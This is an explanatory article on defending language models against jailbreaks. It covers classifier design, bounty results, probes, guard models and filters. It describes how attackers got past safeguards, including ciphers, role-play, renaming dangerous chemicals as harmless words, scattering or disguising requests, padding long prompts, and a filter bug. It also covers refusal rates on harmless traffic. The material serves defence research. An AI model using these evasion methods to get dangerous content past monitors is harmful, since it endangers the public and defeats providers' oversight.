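Chat services show a reply as the model writes it, so a check at the end would come after the user had read everything. The output classifier instead estimates, after every token, how likely it is that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the service stops the reply there. The training loss is:

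$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The text *t*₁:ₜ has *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the full text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier's estimate of *y* after the first *T*′ tokens is *p*. The binary cross-entropy 𝓛_BCE is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and the sum adds it up over every point in the text. The term 𝓛_NTP is the usual error in predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets its weight.

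In use, a single high estimate permanently ends the reply. Training therefore starts with the estimate at each token and gradually replaces it with the highest estimate so far.

### Two months of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Participants knew how the system was built.

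A language model graded each answer by counting the key details it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

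Some of the partial successes exploited the grading more than the defence. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or drew out very long answers that gained marks through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. These attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on the ordinary, refusal-trained model. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

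This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any provider to sell it. The better-known figures of 0.38% extra refusals and 23.7% extra computation come from a later version, whose constitution covered only chemical weapons and listed many more kinds of allowed content. Its classifiers were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they guarded, which limited the extra computation. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automatically generated jailbreaks rather than human attackers. Among 5,681 attempts that used techniques left out of training, no single technique got answers to all ten questions. A version with the same improvements that covered the full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

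In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chemical-weapons safeguards online for a week and invited people to get it to answer eight questions that the safeguards were meant to block. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words such as "water".

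The demo was easier to attack than a real service. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be weapon maker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't act against users who kept triggering them. Even so, a few thousand hours of work by outsiders was enough to find a kind of jailbreak that the bounty programme had not found.

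### Judging a request and its reply together

Attackers can exploit a system that checks the request and the reply separately, and Cunningham and colleagues describe how they have done so. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to assemble the pieces and answer. The request gets past the input classifier because it looks like an ordinary program. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that it gets past the output classifier as a recipe.

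These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-choice science questions. It scored 32.3% under one such attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

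Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. It checks the request first, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. This needed no new training technique, since the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. However, it replaced a smaller output classifier, which increased the safeguards' computation by 50%.

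Paid attackers tested both designs on eight questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. A rebuilt version of the older system had 13 in 695,000 queries (0.0187 per thousand), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (0.0088 per thousand). Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own account, and one of the 2 did so after 100 hours.

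The new rate is less than half the old one, but the comparison is based on only 15 discovered vulnerabilities. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four. If the two systems were equally secure and discoveries came at random, the exchange classifier would do this well about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

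### A quick check for everyone and a slow one for a few

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, and a small classifier can recognise many of them. In a cascade, this classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Because the small classifier doesn't block anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

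$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

The cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage alone uses 33.3%, or 77% of the cascade's total. Escalating fewer exchanges would save little more, because total compute can't fall below that 33.3%. The measured reduction relative to the earlier exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, partly because the newer second-stage classifier itself needed only about a third as much compute.

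Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this cascade production-grade in the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. However, they disclose in a footnote to the fuller paper that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures only what its participants find, so a result of "no universal jailbreak" doesn't mean that none exists.

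### Reading the model's activations

To make the first stage cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. While answering, the guarded model produces activations anyway, so a probe has very little left to compute. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The activations at token *t* are ψₜ, a long list of numbers that can come from one layer or from all layers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight in *W*, then adds up the results and a constant *b*. The function σ turns this raw score into a probability of harm. For example, with two activations (2, 1), weights (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1.5, the raw score is 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the probability is 73%.

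A probe takes the model's activations as input, so the provider needs the model's weights to compute them, but training and running the probe doesn't change those weights. A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so the provider has to train another for each new model, whereas one text classifier can guard several models.

A single odd word can make the raw score jump, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over the latest 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4, which gives a 20% probability of harm. The token that scored 8 would have given almost 100% on its own. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens has a similar effect and needs less memory.

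Another difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge it token by token. A harmful reply often begins with harmless words, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those words as half suspicious. The researchers gave each position a different weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

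The averaged score at position *t* is *z̄*ₜ, and τ (set to 1) controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose a harmful reply has an innocent opening with a score of −3 and a dangerous passage with a score of 3. The passage gets 99.8% of the weight, so the loss barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts the weight on any confident false alarm, which is useful because one alarm could interrupt the reply.

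Probes take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The researchers tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which attackers had sought weapons information. About 1.4% of the attacks got through, nearly as few as with a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two together worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The researchers chose how much weight to give each using the same data they tested on, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

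### The combined system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues designed for live use starts with a probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 exchange classifier. The decision on that traffic combines both scores, weighted 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier. If the probe's own computation is negligible, average computation falls from 0.433 units to 0.055, a factor of about eight, which matches the reduction they report. Combined with the earlier factor of 5.4, this means the system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

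Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four designs, but a second high-risk vulnerability would have raised it above the exchange classifier's rate.

| Anthropic's system | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Refusals on real traffic | Refusals per ten million requests |
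|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

Pooling the results for the newer designs gives a more reliable comparison. They had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, whereas the older design's rate would predict between 18 and 19. The researchers also replaced half the questions and raised the top reward during testing, so the difference may not be due to the design alone. Still, judging the request and the reply together probably helps, and the newer designs certainly use less compute.

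### False positives in ten million requests

Out of ten million requests, the prototype would refuse 4.4 million (44%). The version that covered all the weapons categories would refuse 174,000 (1.74%). The chemical-weapons version would refuse 38,000 more (0.38%) than the model does by itself. The combined system would refuse 5,000 (0.05%).

Anthropic calls the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, but little of it can be due to the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer training and different thresholds, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the new design's 0.050% is about a third lower than that. The 0.38% is also a rough figure, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

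Even a very low false-positive rate means most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of the ten million requests are real attempts to get weapons information, and the system catches 95 of them. It would also flag about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be genuine. A provider that treated every alarm as proof of bad intent would mostly punish innocent users.

Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a chemist may be refused regularly while most people never are.

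### Why Gemini's probes failed on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any classifier to detect, because an attacker's question can look much like a defender's or like everyday programming. Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes that did reasonably well on short prompts missed almost every attack in long ones.

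The failure is easy to see in the simplest design, which averages the score over the whole prompt:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*ⱼ is the activations at token *j*, and *w* is the learned weights. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, so its average is 4. If the user pastes it into 100,000 tokens of program code that score −1 each, the average is about −1, and the request barely affects it.

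The attention probe, a more elaborate design, learns which tokens to give more weight. It had the same problem, because a million slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. Kramár and colleagues could fix this by training on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive, so they looked for designs they could train on short prompts that would still work on long ones.

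One of these, MultiMax, replaces the average with the highest score of any token. It applies several sets of learned weights and adds up their highest scores, so extra text can't dilute a harmful passage. But a long prompt also gives a harmless token more chances to score high by accident. The design they settled on takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, then keeps the highest:

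$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and αⱼ is its learned importance. A single word can't trigger the probe unless its learned importance is far greater than that of its neighbours, and text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't affect a high-scoring window.

The table compares these probes with two Gemini models that were simply instructed to classify the prompt. The long harmless prompts were coding requests padded with related software, and they averaged over 900,000 tokens.

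| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
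| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also searched for better probes. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best ones also relied on the highest score in the prompt. Its final probe performed about as well as the ten-token design.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the Gemini classifiers, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. Anthropic's probe can only pass an exchange or escalate it, but Google's can also flag an attack on its own because it has two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and Gemini classifies the rest. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure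 weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which might suit a service with few attackers. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. For the last column of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid harmful requests inside stories, and the researchers kept only the prompts that still drew a harmful reply. The ten-token probe missed 42.5% of these, about twice as many as Flash did. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns.

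Anthropic is more optimistic about probes and argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This doesn't directly conflict with Google's position, because the two companies' probes work under different conditions. Google's read only the prompt, at a single layer, on a subject where harmful and harmless requests are very similar. Anthropic's read every layer and continue through the reply, where some of the harmful content has to appear if the attacker is to get usable instructions. Still, the Gemini results are a reason not to rely on a probe alone, and Anthropic doesn't do so either.

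### Live safeguards on current models

The Gemini findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe separate monitors as standard for the most capable models, citing Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 as examples.

OpenAI uses a cascade too. Cunningham and colleagues quote the system card for its 2025 model GPT-5, which describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. Only content that does goes on to a check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of an attack. A topic is probably easier to recognise, but filtering by topic sends a large amount of harmless biology to the second stage.

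Because these safeguards are outside the weights, a provider can sell one model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models and says Fable's safeguards make it possible to offer the model to everyone. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

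The provider can also change which requests it blocks from one release to the next. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic designed that model's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code.

A provider can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does when a request triggers Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mostly benefiting people with everyday health questions or biology homework. Counting only refusals would miss the drawback for users whose answers come from the weaker model. For coding, however, Anthropic acknowledges that a new classifier for Fable 5 flags harmless programming and debugging requests more often than before.

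## What can a company do that builds on someone else's model?

A bank that builds its support assistant on a closed API can only send and receive text. It inherits the provider's safeguards and can add its own checks on outgoing requests and incoming replies. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't get a provider's filters, but it can add the same checks and also access the model's internals.

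### Safety instructions in the system prompt

The easiest defence is to write safety rules into the prompt. A self-reminder is an instruction to answer responsibly. An in-context defence adds examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Other methods use an automated search on an open-weight model to find a string of words that makes refusals more likely, and a company can paste the published string into its prompts.

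How well instructions work depends on how well the underlying model already refuses harmful requests. Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks and found that a self-reminder cut attack success by an average of 91% on Llama-3-8B but only 31% on Mistral-7B. On Mistral, it had no effect on an attack that writes the request backwards. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested the same defence on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured an average reduction of 18%. Two of the automatically found strings reduced attack success by about 2%.

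### Filtering out gibberish

Automated searches for jailbreaks often produce strings of near-random text. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model finds too improbable:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The prompt has *n* tokens, and *p* is the probability the scoring model assigns to token *x*ᵢ given the tokens before it. The scoring model doesn't have to be the one that answers, so an API customer can use a small open-weight model to score prompts. Luo and Han used Llama-2-7B.

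If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. If an attacker adds ten tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, to a request of 90 such ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 35, which may not look unusual. A windowed filter that scores ten tokens at a time gives the gibberish a perplexity of 5,000.

On Vicuna, the perplexity filter cut the success rate of an attack based on optimised strings from 93% to 1%. It didn't reduce the success of any of the other four attacks that Luo and Han tried. Three of these use readable text. The fourth adds an optimised string to a written template, whose ordinary wording probably keeps the average perplexity down. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit. The filter also lowered the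 quality of answers to ordinary requests by 8.9%, presumably because it blocked some unusual but harmless requests.

### Changing the prompt at random and taking a vote

A string found by automated search often stops working if a few characters change. A customer can exploit this by having another model paraphrase each request before the main model reads it. SmoothLLM, a method from 2023, damages the prompt at random instead:

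1. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes a random share of the characters in each, for instance 10%.
2. It sends every copy to the model.
3. It checks whether each reply refuses or complies.
4. It returns one of the replies from the majority.

Suppose there are five copies, and the attack still works on a damaged copy 30% of the time. The attacker needs at least three compliant replies. If the copies are independent, the chance is:

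$$\binom{5}{3}0.3^3\,0.7^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.3^4\,0.7 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.163$$

Voting has cut the attacker's chance of success from 30% to 16%. But a harmful request wrapped in an ordinary story doesn't depend on exact spelling. If it works on 90% of damaged copies, the same calculation gives the attacker a 99% chance with voting, compared with 90% without it.

Each message now also requires five calls to the model. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) add in *GUARD-SLM* that such methods are sensitive to their settings. Luo and Han ranked six prompt-changing defences by how well each preserved ordinary answers and kept the best four. SmoothLLM was not among them, so they did not attack it.

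### Asking another model to check

A customer can also send the finished reply to a model and ask whether it is harmful. This can catch attacks that a check on the request would miss, because a well-disguised question may still get a plainly dangerous answer. The checker can be the same model that wrote the reply, though it may then miss the same kinds of harm.

Simple versions of these defences have trouble with long prompts. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested five (input filtering, safety instructions, comparison with known attacks, voting and self-checking) on ten open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The defences stopped straightforward attacks but consistently failed to stop long prompts that used many steps of reasoning.

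Guard models are safety classifiers that a customer can download and run beside the API. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard, which reads a request or a whole conversation and decides whether it falls into any of several listed hazard categories. Meta built the first version in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, and *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the third is based on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion weights, followed in 2025.

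Other developers have released alternatives, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes several of them. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether a request or a reply is harmful and whether the model refused. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", so a children's app and a legal research tool can use the same model with different strictness. PolyGuard covers 17 languages. *GuardReasoner-Omni* also presents its own guard, which reasons before it decides and can handle images, video and audio as well as text. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a reply sentence by sentence as the model writes it, which suits a company that streams replies to users.

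A newer guard isn't necessarily a better one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) collects scores on six public sets of replies. The measure is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, *R*, is the share of harmful replies that the guard flags. WildGuard averaged 81.4 out of 100, Llama Guard 3 70.5, Llama Guard 4 68.9 and Google's ShieldGemma 62.3. These guards use different definitions of harm, so a low score can partly reflect a difference between the guard's definition and the one used to label the test. A customer would do better to test a few guards on its own traffic than to pick one from a ranking.

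### What a host can add

A company with the weights on its servers can read the model's activations, as closed providers do with their probes. Mia and colleagues' detector, GUARD-SLM, looks at the activations of the last token of the prompt, at one layer, before the model starts to answer. By then the model has processed the whole request. The classifier compares the activations with those of known harmless and known jailbreak prompts, using this measure of similarity:

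$$K(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \exp\left(-\gamma\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2\right)$$

The two sets of activations are **u** and **v**, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = 0.5, similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. If the prompt looks like a jailbreak, the host returns a refusal without the model generating any text.

Across nine attacks on three models, Mia and colleagues found that disguised jailbreaks generally produced activations further from those of harmless prompts than plainly worded harmful requests did. The disguise that gets a request past the model's refusal training may therefore make the request easier to detect. The finding comes from two-dimensional plots of the activations, which can make groups look more separate than they are.

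A host can also intervene in the model's computation. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) recorded activations at each layer for harmless and jailbreak prompts, reduced them to a few underlying patterns, and trained a classifier on each layer's patterns. When a new prompt arrives, their method skips the layers where the signs of a jailbreak are strongest. They tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed, so that the model's own refusals couldn't contribute to the result. The method blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be far too much for most services, so the method is more of a demonstration than a product.

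Other methods suppress the activations associated with a jailbreak, or stop the model from choosing tokens that a classifier flags as unsafe. Strict blocking can spoil harmless answers too. The host can also give the model more safety training, for instance with circuit breakers.

These defences protect only the host's own service. Someone who downloads the original weights gets neither the detector nor the altered computation, and any extra safety training stays in the host's copy unless the host publishes it. An attacker could also use a downloaded copy to build a similar detector and practise against it without sending the host any suspicious messages. That would be worthwhile if the host's service gives the model something the weights alone lack, such as access to customer records.

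### Known jailbreaks against a model with filters

Researchers usually test jailbreaks on a model alone, but Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, also filtered the model's input and output. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. They ran ten attacks on seven models, five open-weight and two closed, and tested six filters one at a time. An attempt passed only if the filter missed both the request and the reply, except with GradSafe, which checks only requests.

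The table gives pass rates for two of the attacks on Mistral-7B. In one, a second model keeps revising the prompt, and in the other, the request is written in cipher inside a programming task. The last two columns come from separate tests.

| Filter | Revised prompts that passed | Enciphered requests that passed | Harmless requests flagged | Delay per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 64% | 5% | 0.46 s |
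| Llama Guard | 8% | 20% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 0% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 0% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 11% | 100% | 12% | 40.7 s |
| OpenAI's o3, asked to judge | 1% | 0% | 14% | 7.2 s |

Without a filter, the revised prompts succeeded 98% of the time, so most of these filters would have greatly reduced the success rate. PromptGuard's results are worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. GradSafe needs the weights because it examines the gradients produced by pairing a prompt with a compliant reply. It was by far the slowest and missed every enciphered request. Llama Guard offered the best balance. The general-purpose model o3 caught more but cost about a cent per exchange and flagged more than twice as many harmless requests.

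A request can pass a filter and still not get a harmful answer. The enciphered requests worked on Mistral only 42% of the time even with no filter, so many of the 64% that passed OpenAI's service must have received a refusal or nonsense. The pass rates therefore overstate the remaining danger from these prompts. The false-positive rates are also higher than a company should expect on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

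### Thirteen attacks and five defences

Xu and colleagues compared defences that need different levels of access. Self-reminders, Llama Guard and Aligner (a separate model that rewrites the reply) can work from text. Hidden State Guard (which reads activations) and circuit breakers need the weights. The table shows their results averaged over the 13 attacks, weighted equally.

| Defence | Fall in attack success, Mistral-7B | Fall in attack success, Llama-3-8B | Added delay |
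|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 31% | 91% | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 29.7 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 3.2 s |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 0.2 s |

Reading activations gave the best average protection on both models, which gives companies that host a model an advantage over API customers. Hidden State Guard blocked nearly everything except two types of attack. It cut the success of a multi-turn attack by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama, and of an attack that translates requests into other languages by 20% and 49%. A detector trained mostly on single messages in English would probably have these weaknesses.

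Aligner was slow, and it lowered scores on ordinary problems because rewriting a correct answer can make it wrong. The other text-based defences did little harm to ordinary answers.

Llama Guard did much worse in the tests by Xu and colleagues than in those by Xin and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B, it made no difference to two attacks in which a language model writes the prompts and learns from earlier attempts. Xu and colleagues used it only to check requests, and their attacks could revise a prompt after seeing how the defended system responded. Either difference could explain the gap.

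### Which combinations are worth having?

Luo and Han set out to test defences together, starting with 19 attacks and 15 defences that someone with only text access could use. They narrowed the attacks to five. Each attack had a fixed number of tries at each of 100 harmful requests, from 5 to 80 depending on its type, and succeeded on a request if any try worked. They measured security on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the quality of ordinary answers on three newer models.

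| Combination | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder alone | 18.1% | −6.7% | −0.51 s |
| Requests: Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% | 0.23 s |
| Requests: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |
| Replies: Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% | 0.13 s |
| Self-reminder, then the same two guards on replies | 83.7% | −9.2% | −0.35 s |
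| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on requests, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on replies | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| The same, plus a self-reminder and a third guard on replies | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |

Negative delays are possible because a blocked request needs no answer and a self-reminder may lead to shorter ones.

Checking both requests and replies helped most, because different attacks got past each check. An attack that rewrites the request and hides it inside another task succeeded on about half of the harmful requests with the two guards on requests, but on only about a tenth with the two guards on replies. An attack that buries the request among a series of harmless ones succeeded about 20% of the time against the request guards and 55% against the reply guards. With guards on both requests and replies, the first attack's success rate fell to 4%, while the second's stayed between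 16% and 20%.

Adding more defences often helped little or not at all. Adding a self-reminder to two reply guards gave no extra security and made answers worse. Two reply guards cut attack success by 83.7%, and four cut it by 87.6%. Adding a perplexity filter to three request guards raised the reduction from 94.2% to 95.4%. The order of defences can also matter. Adding refusal examples to the prompt and then a self-reminder cut attack success by 30.5%, compared with 21.9% in the reverse order.

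The results held up on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a different set of harmful requests. Using two guards on each side cut attack success by 92% and 96%. To measure false positives, Luo and Han used 250 harmless requests written to look dangerous. Neither model's system blocked any of these without the added defences. Two guards on each side blocked 7–8%, while Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard blocked 1.2%. The lighter pair stops fewer attacks but may suit a company whose customers often ask about medicines or security.

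Two guards on each side have 35 billion weights in total, compared with 7 billion for the lighter pair. An API customer that didn't want its own hardware would have to rent this capacity. Luo and Han tested only single messages, so their figures don't cover attacks that develop over a conversation.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Most of these figures come from attacks that researchers designed against an undefended model. A filter can do well on such prompts because it has learned what they look like, but a real attacker who gets blocked will try something else. Luo and Han acknowledge that they chose their five attacks on undefended models and may have missed attacks suited to a particular defence.

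In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their method to each one. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success close to zero. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the system's responses and used the most promising prompts to generate better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand. Most of the 12 ended with attack success above 90%.

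One of the 12 was RPO, a string of text, found automatically, that a company can add to its prompts. A language model that learned from each attempt broke it 98% of the time. One successful prompt asked for material for a spy thriller. The string had been tuned to block one collection of attacks and did little against attacks outside it.

A defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail against attackers with ample computing power. They did not try to measure how much work it took to break one, but that matters to a company. Many would-be attackers paste in a prompt they found online, and Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every published technique they tried. They also found that some attacks that were better at evading filters got fewer harmful answers from the model.

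A filter also makes an attacker try more times, which gives the company more chances to notice. But a company that lets users retry without limit loses much of the protection its filters add, because repeating the same prompt can eventually work. In Luo and Han's tests of Claude Sonnet 4 without added defences, one fixed prompt template succeeded about 12% of the time on a single try, but at least once in 15 tries for 44% of the harmful requests.

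## How can a provider respond once a jailbreak is found?

A filter can stop an attempt as it happens. The provider of a closed model can also see which account sent each request, decide who may have an account, and replace the model or its classifiers at any time. These powers matter most after a jailbreak has worked, when the provider needs to identify who used it and stop it from working for anyone else.

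### Logs, bans and reports from outsiders

A safety classifier judges one exchange at a time, but a provider that stores logs can search weeks of traffic and connect requests that seemed innocent individually, such as the steps of a harmful task that an attacker has split up. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. No single exchange would have revealed a campaign of that size. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the provider can also search the logs for earlier uses and train a better classifier on them.

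All this requires the provider to keep customers' data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes 30-day retention of all traffic to those two models as mandatory. Anthropic now exempts some organisations and is preparing a service that will let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. Customers may also worry about who else could see their requests. The US Commerce Secretary has reportedly written that Anthropic agreed to notify the government of malicious activity, and Forrester calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts".

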